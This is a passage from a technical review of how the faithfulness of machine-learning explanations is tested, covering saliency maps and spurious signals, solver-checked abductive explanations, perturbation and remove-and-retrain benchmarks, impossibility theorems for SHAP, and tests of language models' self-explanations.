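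The second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), considers users who haven't been told about the spurious signal. Its example is an engineer who receives a model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. The researchers trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class. They counted a model as spurious only if adding the signal to images from other classes made it switch to the signal's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal only if this happened less than 10% of the time.

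When the signal was a visible tag and the evaluator looked at images containing it, the maps highlighted the tag. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to a map of the tag alone was between 0.65 and 0.81. But the maps of normal models, which did not rely on the tag, also highlighted it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, the gradient map was more similar to the tag map for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A user who saw the tag highlighted could not have told from this which model was defective. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the evaluator knew about the blur.

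The evidence on images without the signal is less clear. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that a spurious and a normal model produce for the same clean image, reasoning that if the maps look alike, the user gets no warning. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which they class as weak. The maps therefore did differ, but this would help only a user who had a normal model to compare with and could tell differences caused by the defect from those between any two networks. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) addresses this question with a measure that applies to all types of explanation, and argues that some of them may be effective for detecting unknown signals.

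Adebayo and colleagues tested how 200 people interpreted the explanations. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants learned in advance which spurious signals might be present. Each saw predictions with SmoothGrad maps, influential training images, concept scores from a method called TCAV, or no explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 whether to deploy the model.

Without a warning, the median rating for the spurious model was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 with each of the three explanation types. The explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. Some of that hesitation was unrelated to the defect, since people who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for the other two. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept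 that the user names and illustrates with example images. It can confirm a suspicion about a hospital tag only if someone thinks to test for the tag.

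## Explanations checked by logical proof

The tests on hand-built networks and planted signals need a model made for the purpose. Logical proof can check explanations of a model trained in the usual way, as long as researchers can write the model's calculations as a formula. It is also the strictest test in use, because an explanation passes only if the input features it identifies guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take.

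Let $\kappa$ be the classifier, $v$ the input and $c$ the prediction for it. A set of features $X$ is sufficient if

$$\forall x\in\mathbb{F}:\ \Bigl(\bigwedge_{i\in X} x_i=v_i\Bigr)\rightarrow \kappa(x)=c$$

where $\mathbb{F}$ contains every possible combination of feature values. Every input that agrees with $v$ on the features in $X$ must therefore get the same prediction. The set of all features passes trivially, so researchers look for a minimal sufficient set, from which no feature can go without breaking the guarantee. They call it an abductive explanation, a sufficient reason or a prime implicant. It is a strict version of the selective explanation from the toy film reviews.

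### How a solver finds a counterexample

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) applied this test to boosted trees, a common type of model for tabular data. Each model consists of many small decision trees, and each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. The model scores each class by adding up the numbers from that class's trees, then predicts the class with the highest score.

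Their worked example sorts animals into seven classes, with one tree per class and one test per tree.

| Class | Test | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | Milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
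| Reptile | Venomous | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

Each row becomes two if-then statements, such as "if the animal has a tail, the amphibian score is −0.0547". Together the statements make up a formula $M$ that describes the whole model. Ignatiev and colleagues then run a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, on the combination

$$X\wedge M\wedge\neg\pi$$

Here $X$ fixes the named features at their actual values, and $\pi$ is the condition that the predicted class has the highest score. Any solution is a counterexample, meaning an input with the same values for those features but a different prediction. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the explanation is sufficient.

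To find a minimal set, the algorithm starts with all the features and tries to drop them one by one. For example, the model classifies a bear as a mammal. The algorithm can drop "no feathers" because milk gives the mammal class 0.3615 and no other class can score more than 0.2853, so there is still no counterexample. It has to keep "milk" because the solver could otherwise find a feathered animal that gives no milk, which the model would classify as a bird. It drops the remaining features for the same reason as "no feathers", which leaves "milk" as the whole explanation. This takes one query per feature. Finding the smallest of all sufficient sets is much harder.

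The model also correctly labels a pit viper a reptile. For this prediction, Anchors gave the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". The same dataset contains a toad that meets all four conditions. The toad has no tail and no venom, so it scores 0.0079 as an amphibian and −0.0445 as a reptile, and the model labels it an amphibian.

The table of scores shows that the rule has other exceptions besides the toad. Two of the rule's four conditions, hair and teeth, do not occur in the model. The rule also leaves out feathers, so it covers any bird without hair, milk, teeth or fins, and the model would label every one of them a bird.

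Ignatiev and colleagues' algorithm repairs the rule to "no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, no legs, tail". The list omits venom, although it is the only feature that can raise the reptile score. With the six listed features fixed, a viper without venom would still be classified as a reptile, scoring −0.0445 against −0.0537 for the next best class. The scores also allow a second minimal explanation, which keeps venom and drops the tail. Dropping both would let the amphibian class win. Which explanation the user sees depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features.

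### Results for boosted trees

Ignatiev and colleagues sort explanations into three groups. An optimistic explanation has at least one counterexample, so its features do not guarantee the prediction. A pessimistic explanation guarantees the prediction but includes redundant features, while a realistic one guarantees it with no redundant features. They trained models with 50 trees per class on five public datasets and checked one LIME and one Anchors explanation for every distinct record. The datasets concern incomes above $50,000 (adult), bad loans (lending), reoffending (recidivism and compas) and credit risk (german).

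| Dataset and number of records | LIME: optimistic / pessimistic / realistic | Anchors: optimistic / pessimistic / realistic |
|---|---|---|
| adult, 5,579 | 61.3% / 7.9% / 30.8% | 80.5% / 1.6% / 17.9% |
| lending, 4,414 | 24.0% / 0.4% / 75.6% | 3.0% / 0.0% / 97.0% |
| recidivism, 3,696 | 94.1% / 4.6% / 1.3% | 99.4% / 0.4% / 0.2% |
| compas, 778 | 71.9% / 20.6% / 7.5% | 84.4% / 1.7% / 13.9% |
| german, 1,000 | 85.3% / 14.6% / 0.1% | 99.7% / 0.2% / 0.1% |

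These are failure rates per explanation, like those of the beer study, but they are far higher. They concern trees, not neural networks.

LIME has a lower share of optimistic explanations than Anchors on four of the five datasets, which is odd because only Anchors is designed to find sufficient conditions. But LIME had an advantage in this comparison. The number of features it lists must be set in advance, and Ignatiev and colleagues used the length of an explanation they had already proved valid, while Anchors had to find the right length itself.

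Explanation length probably also accounts for the result on the lending data, which Ignatiev and colleagues call surprising but do not explain. The smallest valid explanation of a lending decision averages 1.4 features, so in most cases a single feature settles the prediction, and a method that samples altered inputs is unlikely to miss it. Anchors' rules for lending average 1.3 features. For the german data, the smallest valid explanations average 6.3 features, while Anchors' rules average 2.2. In the recidivism data, no valid explanation has fewer than four features, but Anchors' rules average 3.3, so many of them were too short to be valid.

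The failure rates are also high because the test is strict. A rule fails if there is one counterexample among all the combinations of values, whereas Anchors by design accepts a rule that holds 95% of the time. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, defends the strict test by quoting the Anchors designers' own definition, under which changes to the other features "do not matter". But the same definition says that a rule anchors the prediction "locally", and Ignatiev and colleagues themselves were not surprised that local explanations fail across the whole input space.

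### Counterexamples that could never occur

A solver that may combine any values can refute an explanation with an impossible person, such as an unmarried husband. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, deal with this by learning rules about which values go together. If $\varphi$ stands for all these rules, an explanation $X$ now only has to satisfy

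$$\forall x\in\mathbb{F}:\ \Bigl(\bigwedge_{i\in X} x_i=v_i\Bigr)\rightarrow\bigl[\varphi(x)\rightarrow \kappa(x)=c\bigr]$$

so a counterexample counts only if it obeys the rules.

Background knowledge can change whether an explanation is sufficient, as a small decision list (a model made of if-then rules applied in a fixed order) shows. The list predicts a high income for married people, then a low income for men who are not husbands, and a high income for everyone else. A separated man who lives outside a family therefore gets a low-income prediction. Without background knowledge, his sex and living situation are not sufficient to explain this prediction, because the solver can propose a married man who lives outside a family, and he would get a high-income prediction. But in the example's six sample records, every man outside a family is separated. If the solver has to respect that pattern,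 it can no longer propose this counterexample, and the two features are sufficient.

The danger of this approach is that a rule learned from data can exclude counterexamples that occur in real life. The rule in the example holds in six records but is false in general, since many men who live outside a family never married.

For the main experiment, Yu and colleagues used 24 public datasets in 62 versions, which differed in how finely they divided numerical features. They learned rules that had no exceptions in the training data, then checked explanations of decision lists, boosted trees and binarized neural networks, whose weights take only two values. The largest network had hidden layers of 64, 32, 24 and 2 units. The table gives the average share of correct explanations, first without and then with background knowledge.

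| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 49.47% → 91.72% | 72.89% → 93.75% | 58.89% → 95.0% |
| LIME | 6.06% → 31.06% | 38.26% → 60.63% | 8.2% → 47.88% |
| Anchors | 24.03% → 73.85% | 13.85% → 73.0% | 6.57% → 70.1% |

The objection was therefore largely right. When the counterexamples have to be plausible, the failure rate of Anchors falls from about 86% to 27% on boosted trees and from about 93% to 30% on the neural networks. Even then, roughly three in ten explanations do not guarantee the prediction.

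SHAP's figures are much less impressive than they look because of how Yu and colleagues turned each list of SHAP or LIME scores into a set. They kept every feature whose score had the sign that favoured the prediction, and the more features a set contains, the more easily it passes. Most of the correct explanations were much larger than necessary, which Ignatiev and colleagues call pessimistic. The table therefore does not show that a user who reads SHAP's top two or three features would see a sufficient explanation.

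The learned rules may also make all three methods look better than they are. On held-out data, each rule was right about 99% of the time on average, but the solver applies nearly 2,000 rules at once for each dataset. Together they could exclude a fair number of real cases, including some valid counterexamples.

### Does SHAP promise sufficiency?

Background knowledge does not answer the objection from the beer study that LIME and SHAP aim at additive scores, not sufficient sets. Marques-Silva argues, however, that the scores themselves are misleading if they contradict the proofs. In one example, a function of four yes-or-no features returns 1 only if feature 4 is on and exactly two of the first three are on. With all four on, the function returns 0. The first three features guarantee this result and form the only minimal explanation, so changing feature 4 would have no effect. Yet feature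 4 has an exact Shapley value of 0.17, the largest of the four in absolute value, while the others each get −0.12.

The function is small enough to calculate the SHAP values exactly, so this cannot be an approximation error. It does not show that SHAP miscalculates either, because feature 4, like the word "nice" in the toy film review, has no effect on the output for this input but raises the average output when some of the other features are unknown.

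### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Many users would accept an explanation that fails for one input in a million. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, study a softer condition, under which a set of features $S$ passes if

$$\Pr\bigl(\kappa(x)=c \mid x_S=v_S\bigr)\ \ge\ \delta$$

For a set of features $S$ to count as an explanation, at least a proportion $\delta$ of the inputs that share those feature values must get the same prediction. In one example decision tree, features 1 and 3 together guarantee the prediction. Fixing only feature 3 leaves 16 possible inputs, and 15 of them get the same prediction. Since 15/16 is 0.9375, feature 3 is enough by itself if $\delta$ is 0.93.

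The softer condition gives shorter explanations, but they are harder to find. Adding a feature can never break a guarantee under the strict test, but it can lower a probability. If fixing another feature leaves only four of the 16 inputs, including the one exception, the proportion falls to 3/4. An algorithm that drops features one at a time can therefore stop at a set that contains a smaller valid one, although Izza and colleagues rarely saw this happen. They give efficient methods for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and some related models, but not for neural networks. They also treat all combinations of values as equally likely, so their probabilities again include impossible inputs.

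*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) avoids that problem by drawing the free features from a statistical model of the data. In a task of telling handwritten 3s from 5s, the Anchors explanations for a selection of images preserved the prediction with a probability much lower than the 0.95 they are supposed to reach. This is stronger evidence against Anchors than a single counterexample, because it applies the method's own standard to plausible inputs. Anchors estimates the probability on altered copies that it generates itself, so a rule can reach 0.95 on those copies but fall short on realistic images. Marques-Silva also cites earlier work that measured how likely Anchors' explanations were to go with a different prediction, and calls that likelihood significant.

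### How far proofs reach into neural networks

Proofs about tree models take little time. Ignatiev and colleagues needed between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average to validate an explanation. For neural networks, each query is an NP-complete problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case, and an image with 784 pixels needs up to 784 queries. In 2023, Marques-Silva still listed scale as an open problem for neural networks.

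Most research on networks now lets the free pixels vary only within a bounded region around their actual values, rather than take any value. This makes the proofs easier and also tests the claim that local methods are at least valid locally.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, checked explanations of 100 images in this way. Anchors gave a sufficient explanation for 25% of the handwritten digits (MNIST), 17% of the traffic signs (GTSRB) and 3% of the small photographs (CIFAR-10). SIS, which also looks for sufficient features by sampling, gave one for 6% of the traffic signs and none of the photographs. Most of these explanations therefore failed even though the test was restricted to a neighbourhood.

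Two limitations weaken this result. First, the verification software may fail to certify a sufficient explanation, because the range it computes for the network's possible outputs can be wider than the true range. The percentages are therefore safest to read as lower limits. Second, the test looks for the worst case in the region. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to many pixels can change a neural network's answer, and some counterexamples may be of this kind. These prove that the explanation does not guarantee the network's answer, but they do not show that it would mislead anyone about ordinary images.

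Bassan and colleagues' main contribution is a faster way to compute valid explanations. They merge neurons that behave alike to get a much smaller network, whose output is a range that always contains the original network's output. If a set of pixels is sufficient for the small network, it is sufficient for the original. If the check fails when a pixel is left out, the algorithm tests the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample holds there too, the pixel must stay in the explanation. Otherwise the small network is too crude, so the algorithm splits some merged neurons and tries again. The average time per explanation fell from 208 to 122 seconds for the digits and from about 6.5 to 2.8 hours for the traffic signs. Anchors took less than a second on both.

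The method of Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, saves more time by dropping many pixels at once. This is risky if each pixel has passed only its own check. In the pit viper example, the tail and the venom are each dispensable, but not both together. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore add up worst cases. For each rival class $i$, they calculate an upper limit $b_i$ on its lead over the predicted class before any pixel changes, and an upper limit $c_{ij}$ on what pixel $j$ could add to that lead. A batch $A$ of pixels can go if

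$$\max_{i\neq c}\Bigl(b_i+\sum_{j\in A}c_{ij}\Bigr)\le 0$$

because then no rival can overtake the predicted class, even if every pixel in the batch changes in the most harmful way. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, this took 7.4 seconds per explanation, compared with 185 seconds for VeriX+, the best earlier method. The price is that the limits are cautious, so the explanation may keep some pixels it does not need.

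The networks are still tiny. One of the digit classifiers has two hidden layers of 10 neurons each. Its explanations contain 225 of the 784 pixels on average, which is a lot for a person to take in. They guarantee the prediction only if no other pixel changes by more than 0.05, on a brightness scale that usually runs from 0 to 1. If the other pixels could take any value, the explanations would have to be at least as long, and probably much longer.

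In March 2026 Boumazouza and colleagues also presented what they believe are the first formal explanations for a residual network, a deeper design common in image recognition. The network, ResNet-2B, is a benchmark from a verification competition and classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Large language models in use in 2026 are many orders of magnitude bigger, and researchers cannot yet use such proofs to measure how often explanations of those models' outputs fail.

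## Tests that remove or replace the highlighted features

Researchers mostly use perturbation tests to check explanations of ordinary networks, because proofs are too slow for large networks and tests with known ground truth need a model made for the purpose. In a perturbation test, researchers change the features with high scores in an explanation and see whether the output changes as the scores imply. This works on any model they can run many times, including a large language model.

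### Scores and curves

For text, the standard measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which human annotators marked the passages that support each label. Let $f(x)$ be the model's probability for its predicted class on the full text $x$. Let $f(r)$ be the probability when only the highlighted words $r$ remain, and $f(x\setminus r)$ the probability when only those words are missing. Then

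$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r)$$

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, which means that the highlighted words alone nearly preserve the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score, which means that removing those words weakens it. In the toy review from the first section, each pair of words scores better on one of these measures.

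For images, *RISE* (2018) proposed two curves. To draw the deletion curve, an evaluator removes pixels in order of their score, highest first, and plots the probability of the class against the share of pixels removed. An accurate map makes the curve fall quickly, so a small area under it is good. The insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds the original pixels in the same order, so an accurate map produces a large area.

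*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) discusses a picture of an albatross with a deletion area of 0.27. This is the area under the curve of the network's predicted probability for "albatross" as pixels are removed. The area equals the fraction of pixels that must be removed to bring the probability to 0 exactly only if the probability stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. A curve that falls gradually can have the same area. In another example, covering about 4% of the pixels was enough to change the classification.

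None of these scores has a natural pass mark, so evaluators need to compare them with a baseline, usually a random one, to count failures.

### The unnatural-input problem

All these scores have the problem mentioned in the first section. The output may change merely because a photograph full of grey holes, or a sentence with most of its words missing, is unlike the data the model was trained on.

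Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered pictures look unfamiliar to it. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. So only about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost reflect information that a network could no longer recover. The other 63 came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures.

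Removing features without retraining the model can make a bad ranking look good. Hooker and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset in which only four of 16 features carried information about the label. They ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, so the worst possible ranking scored well. With retraining, accuracy did not drop until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

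### Remove and retrain

In the ROAR benchmark (short for "remove and retrain"), Hooker and colleagues computed an attribution map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks on the modified images. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are replaced, the better the map. The benchmark takes a lot of computation, since they made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each.

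Three popular methods, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, did worse than choosing pixels at random, on three datasets and at every level of removal from 10% to 90%. They also did no better than an edge detector, which ignores the network. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, did not help. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the maps before averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

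Hooker and colleagues point out two limits of the test. It measures the accuracy of a retrained network, while the map explains the original one. And if two features carry the same information, removing only one does not lower that accuracy, even if the original network relied on the removed feature.

A less obvious problem is that the hole left by the removed pixels can give away the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a network that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and the evaluator blanks it out. The retrained network can now read the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, and the good map gets a bad mark. They express this as

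$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

where $I$ is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), $x'$ is the damaged picture, $C$ the class and $M$ the shape of the hole. The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test ought to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is what the shape reveals about the class. The third can cancel it, but becomes zero when the hole is plainly visible.

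The random baseline has an advantage in ROAR because the shape of randomly removed pixels carries no information about the class. When an explanation method scores worse than random, the reason may partly be that the shape of the pixels it removed leaks the class.

The shape of the removed region also affects the results, independently of leakage. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs. Retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were randomly scattered, but only 28% when they formed a random rectangle of the same area. Neither choice depends on the network, yet ROAR would rate the rectangle much higher. This is because neighbouring pixels can make up for a scattered missing pixel, while a rectangle can hide the bird.

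Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though sometimes by very little. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. ROAR's bias toward compact regions may account for some of those two methods' success.

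Song and colleagues' proof includes an example in which the label always equals feature 1 and feature 2 is irrelevant. One explainer highlights feature 1 for some models and feature 2 for others. A rule that always highlights feature 1 reveals nothing about any model, but it gets a better ROAR score because removing feature 1 always destroys the information about the label. ROAR therefore rewards maps for finding features that are informative in the data, even if the network used others.

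Rong and colleagues' own benchmark, ROAD, replaces the removed pixels with noisy values estimated from the surrounding ones, so that the shape of the removed area is hard to see. It needs no retraining and reduces computation by up to 99%. But Song and colleagues found that ROAD also gave blurred maps better scores, in 78 of 81 comparisons.

Another solution is to train the model on inputs with parts removed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a language model that learned by filling in masked words, so a mask is a familiar input that means "no information here". Its average benchmark score was within roughly 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. This approach doesn't help someone who has to check explanations of an existing model.

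### Comparison with random words

A remedy that takes less compute is to compare the explanation with a random choice of words, deleting the rest of the sentence in both cases. If deleting most of a sentence is disruptive in itself, it should be about as disruptive whether the remaining words were chosen by an explanation or at random. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, March 2026) introduced a test for language models based on this idea.

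The test takes the fifth of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that an explanation scores highest and removes the rest. It then computes how much of the prediction survives:

$$\mathrm{NSR}=\frac{s(r)-s(\emptyset)}{s(x)-s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for its prediction on the full text, $s(r)$ is the score with only the highlighted tokens, and $s(\emptyset)$ is the score with no text. In the worked example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. An explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive", which alone score 0.72, and an empty input scores 0.50. The highlighted words therefore retain (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79 of the full text's gain over the empty input.

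To judge whether 0.79 is a good score, we can compare it with the scores of 50 random sets with the same number of words. If the explanation scores higher than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

Basu and Chakraborty then repeat the procedure but fill the gaps with passages from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that give the label away. The result still has the length and feel of a normal text, but the new words can counteract the highlighted ones. In the illustration, fillers such as "slow" and "familiar" reduce the win rate from 92% to 44%.

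The main experiment covers seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: short film reviews, long film reviews, news topics, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Basu and Chakraborty used 500 texts per task and two kinds of explanation, attention weights and gradients. Each combination of model, task and kind of explanation is one configuration, for a total of 56.

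With deletion, 18 of the 56 had a win rate below 50%, so their highlighted words did worse than random ones. Of these, 14 used gradients and four used attention. Gradients often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. In a version of the film example, gradients highlighted "a" and "movie", which did worse than every random set.

Of the 18 results below 50%, nine are between 45% and 50%, and only two are under 40%. A method that picked tokens at random would average between about 47.5% and 52.5% over 500 texts in 95% of runs, so four of the 18 results could be due to chance. The published procedure also counts a tie as a loss. In a five-token sentence, the explanation keeps one token and a random draw picks the same one a fifth of the time, so random choice would win only 40% of comparisons. With ten tokens, it would win close to 49%. The clearest case of a below-chance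 result is GPT-2 with gradients on the sentence-pair task, at 29.5%.

Even that case calls for caution, because GPT-2 answered 31% to 34% of the sentence-pair questions correctly, no better than guessing among three answers. In a separate check, GPT-2's win rate for gradients on this task ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% depending on the wording of the prompt.

The choice between deleting and replacing can also decide the verdict.

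| Model, task and explanation | Win rate, words deleted | Win rate, words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B), sentence pairs, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), sentence pairs, gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), sentence pairs, gradients | 97.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), sentence pairs, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

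The first row is the most striking result, but it is an outlier. Across the 21 combinations of model and shorter-text task that used attention, the median gap between deletion and replacement was 1.7 percentage points. On long reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves text that no model can interpret. Basu and Chakraborty recommend running both versions and treating a large gap as a sign that the result is uncertain. This seems sensible, since both versions differ from the model's original input.

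These figures count configurations, and each win rate is an average over 500 texts, so 18 of 56 does not mean that a third of explanations are wrong. The figures also do not apply to LIME or SHAP, because the configurations cover only attention and gradients. The test keeps the highlighted words, so it resembles a sufficiency test and favours selective explanations over additive ones.

Basu and Chakraborty did count individual explanations in a separate test on BERT, an older and smaller language model. LIME beat random words by a statistically significant margin on 11.4% of short film reviews, and Integrated Gradients on none. The other explanations were not necessarily bad, because any true rate under 10% would appear as zero. Each explanation was compared with 100 random sets of words, so its p-value could not fall below 1/101. After correction for testing 500 texts at once, either no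 results are significant or at least 50 are.

They also compared win rates with human judgement on the sentence-pair task, where annotators had marked the words that justify each answer. For the three models they checked, the correlation between a high win rate and overlap with the annotators' words was below 0.04 in absolute value, so explanations that agreed with people were no more likely to pass the test. This is direct evidence from language models that plausibility cannot replace a test of faithfulness, though it comes from one task.

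### What feature scores cannot reveal

Perturbation tests give different results for different perturbations. For some explanation methods, there is a mathematical reason why a good score on one perturbation need not carry over to another. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input.

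The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline (or its average output over a set of baselines). It is linear if, when a model is a sum of simpler models, the model's scores are the sums of the simpler models' scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The model must also come from a class rich enough that its behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the region the user is asking about.

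A network with a single input shows the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare two models:

$$f_A(x)=x,\qquad f_B(x)=\min(4x,\;3-2x)$$

$f_A$ and $f_B$ both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But if the input increases slightly, the output of $f_A$ rises and the output of $f_B$ falls. A loan applicant who raises that feature because of its score would be right under one model and wrong under the other, and couldn't tell from the score which model applies.

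The general statement concerns any rule that turns feature scores into a yes-or-no answer about such a change. Sensitivity is the rule's chance of correctly answering yes, for the least favourable model where yes is true. Specificity is the corresponding chance for no. For every such rule,

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Someone who ignores the explanation and answers yes with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$, which already add up to 1. The result covers questions about a model's local behaviour, whether it relies on a spurious feature, and what a person could change to get a different decision.

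This worst-case result proves that SHAP can fail completely at such tasks, but it doesn't establish how often real explanations do. SHAP may well fail less on trained networks than on $f_B$, and only experiments can show how much less. Under SHAP's own definition, the score of 1 correctly describes the change from baseline to input. The error comes from using that score to predict the effect of a different change.

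If the model is linear, its attribution scores do determine its behaviour. For very small changes, the gradient is informative, and in the example it is 1 for $f_A$ and −2 for $f_B$. A user can also test the model directly by running it on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that researchers should first define what an explanation is for. Simple repeated evaluation of the model can then work better than more complex attribution methods.

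SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both requirements, and the theorem shows that meeting them does not make the scores useful for these questions. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they summarize the theorem as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof relies on functions with many bends, but in *Sum-of-Parts* a single group of correlated features is enough to make any list of individual scores fail. The paper proposes scoring groups of features together and proves that grouped scores can represent those functions.

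### SHAP inside a language model

Researchers also use attribution to find out which internal features of a language model affect its output. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP on this task by directly changing features inside GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, is trained to represent the activity in one of the model's layers as 32,768 features, most of which are zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognize.

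Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, a linear one and a neural network, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features. They used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the classifier's output. They then took the 116 features that the linear classifier used and that were active in at least 5% of reviews, raised them one at a time inside GPT-2, and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

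Larger SHAP scores were weakly associated with larger effects, with a rank correlation of 0.256 for the linear classifier and 0.279 for the small network. SHAP scores did not predict whether a feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful" (correlations of −0.054 and −0.157, neither reliably different from zero).

This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears, because Xie and Al-Moubayed applied SHAP to the classifier but tested the intervention on GPT-2. For the linear classifier, the SHAP scores are exact, so any mismatch must arise between the classifier and the language model. The researchers chose this design because people who use such classifiers want to learn about the language model.

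The result for direction also has an arithmetical explanation. The researchers averaged each feature's signed score over 2,000 reviews. For the linear classifier, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those reviews and its mean in 100 background reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference is mostly sampling noise, its sign is close to arbitrary, and the correlation should be near zero. Scores for single reviews, which do not have this problem, predicted the direction slightly better, with average correlations of 0.144 and 0.094 among active features.

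A further experiment used pairs of sentences that differed in a known way. The researchers either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then checked whether SHAP ranked the internal features that had changed above others that had not. A perfect ranking scores 1 on their measure and a random one scores 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. Yet GPT-2's preference shifted in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs, so the deletions usually had an effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that this effect was spread over many features, each of which changed too little to detect. Attribution methods had similar trouble with absent features in the tests with known ground truth. The SHAP results come from one task and one layer of a model far smaller than those in current use.

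### When language models explain themselves

A language model can also explain its own answer in words. Such an explanation has no scores to rank and no highlighted words to delete, so it needs another kind of test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question.

The researchers took seven public datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and turned the records into yes-or-no questions in plain English. Each of 18 models answered a question and explained its answer. The researchers then picked a second record that differed from the first in at most two features. Using a real record avoids the unnatural inputs that cause problems in deletion tests. Five other language models guessed how the original model would answer the second question, once without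 seeing its explanation of the first answer and once with it. The study used 7,000 such pairs of questions.

The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

The gain is the fraction by which explanations reduce the predictors' error rate. If an explanation raises their accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or a third. The explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

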